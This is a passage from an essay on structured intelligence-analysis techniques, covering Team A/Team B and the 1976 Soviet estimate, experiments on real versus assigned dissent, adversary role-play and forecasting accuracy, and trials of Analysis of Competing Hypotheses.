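Giving people permission to think differently does not ensure that they will question the assumption that matters. The Red Cell did not help in at least one important case. It was about a year old when the agencies wrote their 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. If the WMD Commission was right that the agencies never produced a paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed those weapons, then the Red Cell did not write one either.

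### How Team A/Team B is supposed to work

The handbook recommends Team A/Team B when analysts already hold two or more strong, competing views. Each team gathers evidence for its explanation, notes missing information and sets out its assumptions and reasoning. The teams then present their cases and answer each other, ideally before a jury of colleagues who can question both sides and suggest further research.

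The procedure can introduce a neglected explanation to people who would otherwise hear only one, but somebody must think of that explanation before the teams form. Having two teams may also encourage everyone to assume that one of the two explanations is right. An analyst who suspects there is a third would need to add another team, or at least have the jury keep in mind that both explanations could be wrong.

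### The 1976 exercise

The technique takes its name from an exercise on Soviet aims. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby delayed, and the board asked again in the spring of 1976, when opposition to détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, was growing. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed.

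There were three exercises, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Each had an A team of government analysts, who were already updating the annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, and a B team selected by Bush and a committee of the board. According to Marchio, the B teams on air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The exercise on objectives is the one people remember, and "Team B" usually means only the B team from that exercise.

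Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. The other members were William Van Cleave, an academic specialist in nuclear strategy, Thomas Wolfe of RAND, and two retired generals, John Vogt and the same Daniel Graham who had promoted devil's advocacy under Colby. They had five advisers:

- Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow
- Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviets on arms control
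- Seymour Weiss, another former ambassador
- Jasper Welch, an Air Force general
- Paul Wolfowitz, of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Team B acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. This made the exercise a poor test of whether a fresh look at the evidence would lead to a different conclusion, because the participants had been chosen largely for already holding one.

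Team B accused the agencies of counting weapons while neglecting what Soviet leaders said and wrote. It also accused them of mirror imaging, by assuming that Moscow shared American ideas about nuclear stability. Team B argued that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, saw détente as a way to gain advantage, and ultimately sought global dominance. It warned that the Soviets might expect to achieve, within about ten years, enough military superiority to pursue that aim much more aggressively.

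### What later evidence showed

Some of Team B's forecasts were specific enough to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Cahn, who wrote *Killing Détente*, a history of the exercise, put the actual number at about 235. Team B also saw little economic limit on the Soviet build-up, but in 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed to about 2% a year since 1976 and that weapons purchases had barely grown.

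In 1989 an internal CIA review found that the agency's own estimates since the mid-1970s had repeatedly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental forces. On that question, a useful second team would have argued that the official estimate was too high. The WMD Commission made a related criticism in 2005, saying that contrarian groups should not just take a harder line, as Team B had.

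Claims about Soviet objectives are harder to check than claims about bombers. After the Cold War, the defence contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon. The interviews confirmed part of Team B's case: Soviet commanders had made serious plans to fight a nuclear war and had not simply adopted American ideas of deterrence. But the interviewers concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the prospect of nuclear war deterred Soviet leaders. One general, Andrian Danilevich, described a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button that launched missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich said that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked for assurance that it was only an exercise.

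These are memories, some of them twenty years old, from people who had reasons to present their former government as cautious. They still suggest that Team B treated preparations for nuclear war as much stronger evidence of a drive for world domination than they were. A government that wants to dominate the world would prepare to fight a nuclear war, but so would one that fears an attack and hopes to survive it. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and that the preparations are 90% probable under the first and 80% under the second. Seeing the preparations should then raise the probability of the first only from 50% to 53%.

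Team B also protected some of its claims from contrary evidence. It found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. The Soviet navy did work on such methods, so the idea was not absurd. But if analysts don't treat the failure to find a system as evidence against its existence, they can defend almost any hypothesis. The agencies had the opposite weakness if they neglected intentions because weapons were easier to count, as Team B said.

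The two sides presented their cases to the advisory board, which had pressed for the exercise and was hardly neutral. Somebody then leaked Team B's conclusions, which angered Bush, and opponents of détente used them in public debate. Heuer, who remembered the exercise, thought structured debates were useful but regretted that the agencies had named one after an episode he associated with "predictable failure and entrenched warfare".

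Pipes defended the team by saying that its task was to make the strongest case for a different view, not to produce a balanced estimate. That fairly describes a B team's job, but it means someone else must weigh the case and ask whether both teams have missed something. The format worked better on air defences and missile accuracy, which suggests that it may suit narrow, technical questions. When the dispute is about a rival's objectives, each side has more room to read the same evidence in its own way.

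### Experiments on real and role-played dissent

Experiments can show what a group would have thought without its dissenter, which historical cases cannot. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a minority that really held its view with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose personal view people did not know, one they knew agreed with his assigned case, and one they knew disagreed with it. The real minority led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did.

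The version in which the advocate believed his own case suggests that insincerity is not the only problem with devil's advocacy. People may take a position less seriously when they know it was assigned, even if the person arguing for it happens to hold it. An agency would therefore gain less than it might expect by choosing a sincere dissenter and giving him the official title.

In an earlier companion study, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared what people thought about after hearing either a real dissenter or a devil's advocate. Real dissent stimulated more original thinking, while a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further support for what they already believed. This is a serious risk for an agency, because a team that has answered its official critic may feel that it has tested its judgment when it has only found more arguments for it.

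Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested what groups choose to read. They asked 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations which option they favoured in a decision, then put them into 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate, so the researchers could compare real and assigned disagreement within one experiment.

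Groups whose members really disagreed showed less confirmation bias in choosing what to read than groups with a devil's advocate. Confidence seems to explain part of the effect, since people who are less sure of a decision have more reason to look at evidence against it. This finding applies mainly to how analysts weigh explanations, although reading more widely could also help them think of a new one.

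### Does the dissenter have to be right?

A group whose members disagree may decide better simply because one of them already knows the answer. Researchers separate that benefit from the effect of disagreement itself by using a task called a hidden profile. Each member has only part of the evidence, and the best choice becomes clear only when they combine it.

In an invented version, three analysts are explaining the missile halt. All of them have seen the same three reports that point to a fuel shortage, and each has also seen two reports, unknown to the others, that point to a hidden site. Each analyst therefore favours the shortage, by three reports to two. Together, though, they have six reports for the hidden site and only three for the shortage.

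Groups are bad at pooling information that is divided among their members. In the original 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when it was divided among them. Members tend to agree quickly on what most of them already prefer, and they talk more about information that everyone has. Groups with two opposing factions chose the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that began in agreement, although Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help.

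In a later, seemingly more encouraging study, groups whose three members each preferred a different option solved the problem 50% of the time, compared with 5% when one member disagreed with the other two and 0% when all agreed. But there were only three options, so a group with three different preferences always included someone who favoured the right one.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a choice among four job candidates, so that all three members could disagree without any of them preferring the best candidate. Groups that began in agreement hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that disagreed did significantly better even when all three members were wrong, and better still when one was right. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed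 with each other. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly because it led groups to discuss the case more intensively.

A dissenter with a mistaken theory may therefore still help colleagues discover what they collectively know. For example, an analyst who wrongly blames a design fault for the missile halt might prompt the others to mention the reports of a hidden site. However, the groups in the experiment had the candidates' names from the start. The experiment shows that disagreement helps people choose from a list, but it did not test whether disagreement helps them think of the right explanation when it is missing from the list.

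### Why some studies favour devil's advocacy

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis was more favourable to devil's advocacy. It found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation and no organised criticism. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, citing Schwenk's review among other evidence, accept that such artificial dissent improves decisions. This conflicts with Nemeth's work less than it seems to, because the researchers compared devil's advocacy with different things and measured different results.

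| Research | What it compared | What it measured | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwenk's meta-analysis | Devil's advocacy and uncriticised expert advice | Quality of decisions | Devil's advocacy |
| Nemeth and colleagues | A real minority and three kinds of devil's advocate | Number and quality of solutions | The real minority |
| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Real disagreement and devil's advocacy | One-sided search for information | Real disagreement |
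| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Groups with and without real disagreement | Whether the group chose the best option | Groups with disagreement |

A devil's advocate can be better than no criticism and worse than a sincere opponent. Schwenk's comparison is more relevant to a manager whose team all agree, because that manager may have no sincere opponent available. Nemeth's comparison matters more to a manager who has a real dissenter and is thinking of replacing that person with a less troublesome devil's advocate.

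The measures also capture different kinds of help. An advocate who finds a fault in a recommendation can improve the final decision without leading anyone to a new idea. A real dissenter may prompt many ideas that do not improve the decision, because original ideas are often wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that part of the benefit in studies of devil's advocacy might come from the structure it gives a discussion rather than from the dissent.

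None of these experiments measured whether groups listed the true explanation more often. Nemeth and colleagues came closest by counting solutions and rating their quality, but a good solution to a problem is not the same as the true cause of an event. The Oklahoma group's task would also suit a direct test of this question, with a real dissenter, a devil's advocate or neither in each group.

Until someone runs that test, agencies have more reason to look for real disagreement than to assign it. The 2002 experiment suggests an easy way to do so, because the researchers found dissenters by asking people for their opinions before any discussion. A manager could ask analysts to write down privately which explanation they favour and how sure they are, and then put people who differ on the same team. If everyone gives the same answer, the manager could ask analysts from another office before appointing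 a devil's advocate.

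## Does playing the adversary reveal what the adversary wants?

In red-team analysis, analysts reason from the adversary's position to try to correct their failure to see how a situation looks to the adversary. That failure led analysts to misread Sadat in 1973 and Saddam Hussein in 2002. A devil's advocate, by contrast, can attack a judgment without knowing anything about the other side.

The CIA's handbook recommends a team of people who know the adversary's culture, habits of thought and working conditions, ideally including some who have lived in the country. They ask questions in the first person, such as "How would I read this news?", "What would worry me?" and "Whose advice would I trust?" They then write the papers that the adversary's staff might write, with recommendations or decisions. For the country that stopped testing missiles, the team might draft a memo from the general in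 charge of the programme to his president. While writing it, someone might realise that the general would fear a foreign strike on the test site and ask to move, which would add the hidden site to the list of hypotheses.

The term "red teaming" causes confusion because it also means testing a plan or a computer system by attacking it. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, uses the term for playing the adversary, for devil's advocacy and for probing new military concepts for weaknesses. Attack testing has an easier standard to meet because a tester who breaks into a network has proved that somebody could do it, whatever any real enemy intends. An analyst can write a convincing memo as a foreign general without proving anything about what the general will do.

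### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba. On September 19 the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They wrote that a base for medium- and intermediate-range missiles would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage but would not fit past Soviet practice or present Soviet policy. On October 14 an American spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba.

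In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) defended the estimate his office had produced. His analysts had asked whether the Soviets would put long-range missiles in Cuba. They reasoned that Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises, must know how furious Americans were about a communist Cuba, and would not take the risk. The analysts had also considered the Soviet aim of deterring an American attack, but Kent admits that they did not go on to argue that the Soviets might see long-range missiles as an even stronger deterrent.

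According to *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), that connection was close to Khrushchev's actual reasoning. He feared an invasion and calculated that the United States would not dare to act if it discovered the missiles once they were ready to fire. Smith writes that the estimators had imagined a "Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. This was mirror imaging, but they also made the mistake of relying on Soviet precedent, which means assuming that an adversary will act as it did before, not as an American would.

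Photographs of the missiles would have corrected the conclusion, but there were none by September 19. Kent thought only two or three of more than a thousand reports from observers on the ground should have raised the alarm, and those arrived after the estimate was finished. To correct the reasoning, the analysts needed to know how Khrushchev expected Washington to respond, which analysts cannot learn by imagining themselves in the Kremlin. Kent wondered afterwards whether the Soviet ambassador had reported the American mood, and whether Moscow had ignored him because it trusted stolen documents more.

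They could still have noticed how much their estimate depended on this assumption. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of missiles was 2% if Khrushchev expected them to provoke an invasion and 50% if he thought he could get away with it. An analyst who was 95% sure that Khrushchev expected an invasion would put the overall chance of missiles at about 4%. One who was only 70% sure would put it at about 16%, without any new evidence from Cuba. The analysts had also heard the contrary view from the CIA's director, John McCone, who had been warning of missiles since August.

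Critics irritated Kent by saying that his office should have put itself in the Soviets' place. He compared them to people who tell pastry cooks about wheat flour, because his Soviet specialists always tried to reason like Soviet leaders and had done so in this case. He also described an intelligence service whose mock Kremlin staff included former Communists. The group soon produced flawless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Kent thought no actual Soviet leader would have considered them.

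Kent had an estimate to defend and gave no record of what the mock staff predicted, so this is only an anecdote. But it illustrates a real danger, which is that people who know a culture well may play a typical member of it when the analyst needs to understand one particular leader. Kent guessed in 1964 that Khrushchev had thought the United States was losing its resolve. Smith, with the benefit of later historical research, says that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive. An experienced estimator could apparently get Khrushchev's reasons wrong even when he knew what Khrushchev had done.

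### Imagining a role and acting it out

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether putting oneself in another's place helps to predict decisions. They took real conflicts with known outcomes, disguised the names, and asked people to choose the decision from a short list.

In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to forecast decisions in nine conflicts only by imagining how each side saw the situation. They collected 101 forecasts from 27 postgraduates at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 107 from 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. The postgraduates were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, while picking at random from the possible decisions listed would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, with each person playing one of the people involved, their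 decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes such a session. Each group acted out a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, with two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read their roles, then a description of the dispute. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged their own meetings. If they had not agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. At the end, each player recorded the group's decision or, if time had run out, what they thought it would have been. The result matched the real settlement in 18 of 22 groups, although most players were university students with no special knowledge of the dispute.

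Green (2005) combined the results for eight conflicts in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. Students using only their own judgment made 354 forecasts, 23 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, made 101, and groups of role-players made 105. The table gives the share of forecasts that were right.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
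|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and owners dispute pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| A telephone company resists a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel managers consider buying new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
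| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-players forecast most accurately in all eight conflicts. If they had been no better than the game theorists, the chance of their beating them in all eight would have been 1 in 256. The most common role-play outcome was correct in seven conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was correct in three. Game theorists with more than five years' experience were no more accurate than newer ones, nor were those who spent longer on a problem more accurate than those who worked quickly.

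The most relevant conflict for intelligence work is the dispute between Iraq and Syria, whose armies were massing on their common border in 1975. Role-players were right in nine of ten sessions and game theorists in six of eight, but the difference is too small to mean much. The students' unaided judgment was also well above chance. The advantage of role-play is therefore less clear in this conflict, the only one between governments, than in the average across all the conflicts.

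### Why acting might work when imagining does not

One possible explanation is that role-players share a human psychology with the people they represent. A student playing a nurse can feel insulted by a low offer, much as a nurse would. Another is that interaction reveals constraints that a person thinking alone overlooks. A lone forecaster may decide that the union will accept 3%, while a player who offers 3% finds out immediately that the other side refuses it.

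The failure of role thinking suggests that human psychology alone does not explain the accuracy of role-playing. The naval postgraduates shared that psychology with the role-players but did little better than guessing. Green also cites earlier work in which Armstrong found that giving lone judges the role descriptions did not make them more accurate. Something about acting out the conflict therefore seems to matter. However, it might matter because it provokes human reactions that people may not foresee, such as how angry they become when someone across the table makes an offer.

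Green's study includes a small test of whether players need to resemble the people they play. In some of the steel company sessions, he gave the chairman's role to students who considered themselves natural leaders, and the finance or planning roles to those who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups reached the real decision, compared with five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) advises choosing players somewhat similar to the people they represent. These results give that advice little support, but 17 groups are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

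Another case suggests that opponents need not meet for role-playing to predict a decision. In a conflict between a drug company and the consumers of one of its drugs, all the players took the roles of company board members. Nobody represented the consumers, so the players could not discover what the consumers would accept. Their decisions still matched the real one in 76% of 83 sessions, compared with 34% for unaided judgment and 20% for chance. Taking responsibility for a decision with colleagues may be enough to make role-playing accurate, at least when the other side has little chance to respond.

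The results favour interaction over solitary imagination, but they do not show which part of the interaction is responsible for the advantage. They also cannot show whether the players need to share a psychology with the parties they play, because all of them were human. This limitation matters when an adversary's motives are very unfamiliar, and even more when someone wants to play an AI system.

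A better test would give the same conflict to groups of the same size. Some groups would discuss it as outsiders, some would play one side, and some would divide into both sides and play against each other. If the outsiders did as well as the others, the roles would matter less than the discussion. If only the groups with both sides did well, role-playing would require the opposing sides to interact.

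The CIA's version of red-team analysis falls between the methods that Green and Armstrong compared. An analyst who writes the adversary's memo alone comes close to role thinking, which barely beat chance. A team that argues over the memo in character is more like the drug company's board. With little extra effort, an agency could bring the exercise closer to the role-plays by having a few colleagues play the American government and respond to each decision the red team makes.

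### Criticisms of the experiments

Two commentaries on the 2002 results, by Ido Erev and colleagues and by Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might predict some kinds of conflict better than others. Green responded by adding three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict: the takeover, the pay grade and the Euphrates. Game theorists were 39% accurate on these, up from 26% on the earlier five, while role-players were 63% accurate. This answers part of the objection, but eight conflicts are still a small sample, and Green chose them partly because information about them was easy to find.

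The eight conflicts also leave out the drug company case, the only conflict in which game theorists beat the role-players, by 84% to 76%. Green excluded it because the opposing sides did not interact. Armstrong had recommended the exclusion in *Assessing Game Theory*, a favourable commentary on the 2002 study. Including the case would raise the game theorists' average from 31% to 37% and leave the role-players at 63%, so the exclusion does not explain the gap.

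Independent replication would be more valuable than further analysis of the same cases. In 2005 Green could find no comparisons of this kind except his own and Armstrong's, and the two also wrote the role-thinking study together. The game theorists were volunteers. Green approached 558 people for the first study and received forecasts from 21, and he saw no sign that they had built formal models. The experiments therefore compare role-play with the opinions of game theorists and provide less evidence about game theory itself.

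### Predicting a decision and finding an objective

The right answer was already on the list, so the participants did not have to think of it. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the conflict was over. Each player also received a description of the role and the dispute from someone who understood both. An analyst playing Khrushchev in September 1962 would have had to write that description first, and could easily have repeated the estimators' mistake in it.

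Role-play can produce an outcome nobody expected, although the evidence for this is anecdotal. Green recounts that Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of competing generators before a new market opened. They behaved so differently from how they thought the market should work that the company ignored the result. A manager later said the exercise had predicted what happened, "to our cost". He was recalling one striking success, and companies have less reason to remember exercises that misled them.

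Analysts who do not know an adversary's objective could run the same role-play with several briefs. In 1962, some groups might have played a Khrushchev who feared an invasion of Cuba, and others a Khrushchev who thought the Americans lacked resolve. If six out of ten groups with the first brief chose to send missiles and only two out of ten with the second did, then discovering missiles would favour the first motive by about three to one, assuming the players were a good guide to Soviet leaders. If hardly any group sent missiles under either brief, the analysts should suspect that they had left out a motive. They would still have to think of that motive themselves before they could write a brief for it.

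## Does comparing rival explanations in a matrix improve judgment?

Analysts who have thought of several possible motives or causes still have to decide among them. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is the best-known structured technique for this, and one of the few that researchers have tested on working intelligence analysts. Richards Heuer developed it for analysts with particularly difficult problems. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, in his 1999 book, sets out eight steps:

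1. Brainstorm the possible hypotheses with analysts who have different perspectives.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but is not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and note how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
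4. Reword, combine or add hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few crucial pieces of evidence were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
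8. Name future events that would show the situation taking a different course.

Heuer reasons that few people can keep five hypotheses in mind and check each new report against all of them. Most people test only their favourite, find plenty of support for it, and do not notice that the same evidence fits its rivals. Filling in the matrix one row at a time should show them which evidence is diagnostic.

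The table uses invented evidence to apply the technique to the country that stopped testing missiles. Ratings run from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent), and the last row adds up only the negative ratings.

| Evidence | Fuel shortage | Diplomatic gesture | Hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers left the test site | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Factories are still making missile engines | −1 | 0 | +2 |
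| The government announced the halt | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Satellites have found no other test site | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total of negative ratings | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The announcement fits every hypothesis equally, so the analyst would remove it at step 4. The hidden-site hypothesis ranks last because satellites have not found a site, even though two pieces of evidence fit it better than they fit either rival. But a government with a hidden site would try to hide it from satellites. Heuer tells analysts not to confuse an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one, and to ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the hypothesis were true. An analyst who took this advice might change the −2 to 0, which would move the hidden-site hypothesis from last place to first. The ranking therefore depends on a rating that the arithmetic cannot determine.

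### A first step with almost no method

Heuer's chapter cites the Oklahoma group's final report as evidence that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. But his first step, generating hypotheses, is little more than a meeting where colleagues with different backgrounds raise every possibility, however remote, before judging any. In the brainstorming experiments, people who talked together produced fewer ideas than the same number working separately.

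Heuer advises analysts to consider more hypotheses when they are more uncertain or the stakes are higher, although more than seven may be unmanageable. He also advises them to keep deception on the list until they have searched for it systematically, because a well-planned deception leaves little evidence. This reminder is useful, but it covers only one kind of explanation that analysts might leave out.

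Step 4 gives analysts another chance to add hypotheses. If every column is full of negative ratings, the true explanation may be missing from the matrix. An analyst who goes straight to step 5 and picks the column with the fewest negative ratings could easily overlook this.

Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests in 1998, which American intelligence agencies had seen no sign of. He writes that if analysts had used ACH, one of their hypotheses would "certainly" have been that India was planning a test and concealing the preparations. His advice about deception makes his claim plausible, but he was writing after the tests, and step 1 does not ensure that analysts who expect no test will list a secret one as a hypothesis.

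### Counting only the evidence against

The scoring rule in step 5 is the most disputed part of ACH. Heuer argues that consistent evidence can never prove a hypothesis, because it may fit others too, while a single piece of inconsistent evidence may be enough to reject one. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which hypothesis A has ratings of {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} on five pieces of evidence and hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. Counting only negative ratings gives A a score of −2 and B a score of −1. ACH therefore ranks B as more likely, even though A fits four of the five pieces very well and B has little to do with any of them.

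Bayes' rule takes account of support as well. Suppose that a rating of +2 means the evidence is 90% probable under the hypothesis, and that +1, 0, −1 and −2 mean 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their probabilities can simply be multiplied:

- For A, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.066.
- For B, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.026.

If A and B started out equally likely, A is now at 71% and B at 29%, which reverses the ACH ranking.

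The result depends on how strong the contradiction is. If −2 meant 2% instead of 10%, B would lead with 67%. Heuer's rule therefore works best when a hypothesis makes some piece of evidence almost impossible, which is rare in intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is a claim about a particular case, and a single report against it may be wrong.

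ACH also has no step for prior probabilities, so analysts may forget that some explanations were much more likely than others to begin with. It also does not define "consistent". One analyst might take the word to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, and another that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence.

Some of these criticisms apply less to Heuer's chapter than to later versions of the technique. Heuer calls the ranking by negative ratings "rough" and writes, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also lets analysts enter in each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is what Bayes' rule requires. A widely used software version calculates the scores from the analyst's ratings and ignores supporting evidence. Analysts following the British defence ministry's handbook score how likely the evidence would be under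 each hypothesis and add up the scores, so supporting evidence does count. Two agencies that both teach ACH could therefore rank the same hypotheses differently.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative test of ACH is a trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months' experience. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day ACH course and then use all eight steps. The other half took the course after the experiment and could approach the problem however they liked. In 2018, Mandel and colleagues reported on the analysts' probability judgments, and in 2019, Dhami and colleagues reported on how the same analysts had worked.

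The problem concerned an imaginary region with four tribes: the Acanda (5% of the population), the Bango (20%), the Conda (30%) and the Dengo (45%). A captured man had revealed 12 facts about himself under a truth serum, and the analysts knew how common each was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. The analysts had to judge how likely he was to belong to each tribe.

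Bayes' rule gives an exact answer if the 12 clues are independent. The man's age alone raises the probability that he is Conda from 30% to 39%, and that he is Dengo from 45% to 58%. After all 12 clues, the correct probabilities are 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
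| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between a clue's rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The two groups were about equally good at choosing the right tribe, and neither did much better than the one in four expected from guessing. The ACH group's probabilities were somewhat less accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make assessments worse. The evidence more safely supports the weaker conclusion that ACH did not improve accuracy in this trial.

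ACH users were much better at rating how useful each clue was, as one might expect after comparing every clue with every hypothesis. But ACH users who rated the clues well were no more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them badly, while in the other group better ratings went with more accurate probabilities. ACH users seem to have learned something about the evidence but failed to use what they learned when they combined the clues.

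The problem's figures suggest one reason. Suppose an analyst rates a clue −1 for a tribe if fewer than half of its members would match the man, and −2 if only 10% would. The Acanda, Bango and Conda then tie on −7, although their correct probabilities range from 8% to 46%. The Dengo, who should be second, come last on −9. Other rating rules would give different scores, but most ACH users did end up with ties.

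Ignoring the tribes' shares of the population could also lead an analyst to the wrong tribe. An analyst who weighed all 12 clues correctly but started with a 25% probability for each tribe would give the Acanda 36% and the Conda 33%, and so would choose the Acanda, who are the least likely of the four.

The groups' methods differed less than the design suggests. Only five of the 25 ACH users relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as the technique requires, while 19 added up evidence both for and against. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 14 drew an ACH-style matrix on their own initiative. The trial is therefore a better test of teaching ACH to analysts than of ACH followed exactly. However, the three-way tie suggests that relying only on inconsistent evidence would not have helped much.

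The trial did not test hypothesis generation, because the researchers supplied all four hypotheses. ACH users began by copying the tribes' names from the page. Researchers could adapt the problem to test hypothesis generation by describing only three of the tribes, giving the man characteristics that fit none of them well, and seeing whether ACH users were more likely to suspect that he came from somewhere else.

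### Other trials

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, described an earlier test in a paper that the Joint Military Intelligence College published in January 2000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found significant advantages in ACH over less formal approaches. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues call his results mixed in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not another.

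Cheikes and colleagues ran their own experiment at MITRE, a research organisation. They gave 24 people three hypotheses about the cause of a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa: a sailor had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or a sailor had planted a device. Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the hypotheses after each batch. The early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, but by the end friction had the least evidence against it.

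If ACH had helped people change their minds, its users should have moved towards friction. They still favoured ramming at the end, by 36 points to 32, while people without ACH favoured it by 43 to 29. The difference between the groups was also small enough to be due to chance. Nobody has conclusively established the cause of the explosion, so the experiment cannot show who was right.

The researchers also measured confirmation bias by checking whether people gave more weight to evidence for a hypothesis they already preferred. ACH greatly reduced this bias among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis but had no effect on those with experience, who showed less bias overall. This may mean beginners benefit most, but each of the four subgroups had only five or seven people, and the researchers had not recruited them to make this comparison.

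Later experiments were no more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that Martha Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Whitesmith argues that a study with fewer than 50 participants can still have enough statistical power. A chapter on her meta-analysis, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, finds no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other work, which makes experiments on students more relevant to intelligence agencies.

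*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment. Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them collect more evidence. Some students learned ACH, while the rest read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect, and they rated his guilt similarly. ACH had little bias to correct, and only about a third of the students who learned it said they had used the matrix.

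Dhami and colleagues also ran two studies. In the first, 161 staff and students at a British university chose between two hypotheses, using evidence already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with each. One hypothesis had more evidence for it, but the other was stronger when the evidence against each was also considered. Most people who saw an ACH-style matrix or plain text chose the first hypothesis, while most who saw the matrix turned on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, chose the second. This is evidence against Heuer's layout, although it comes from a single problem.

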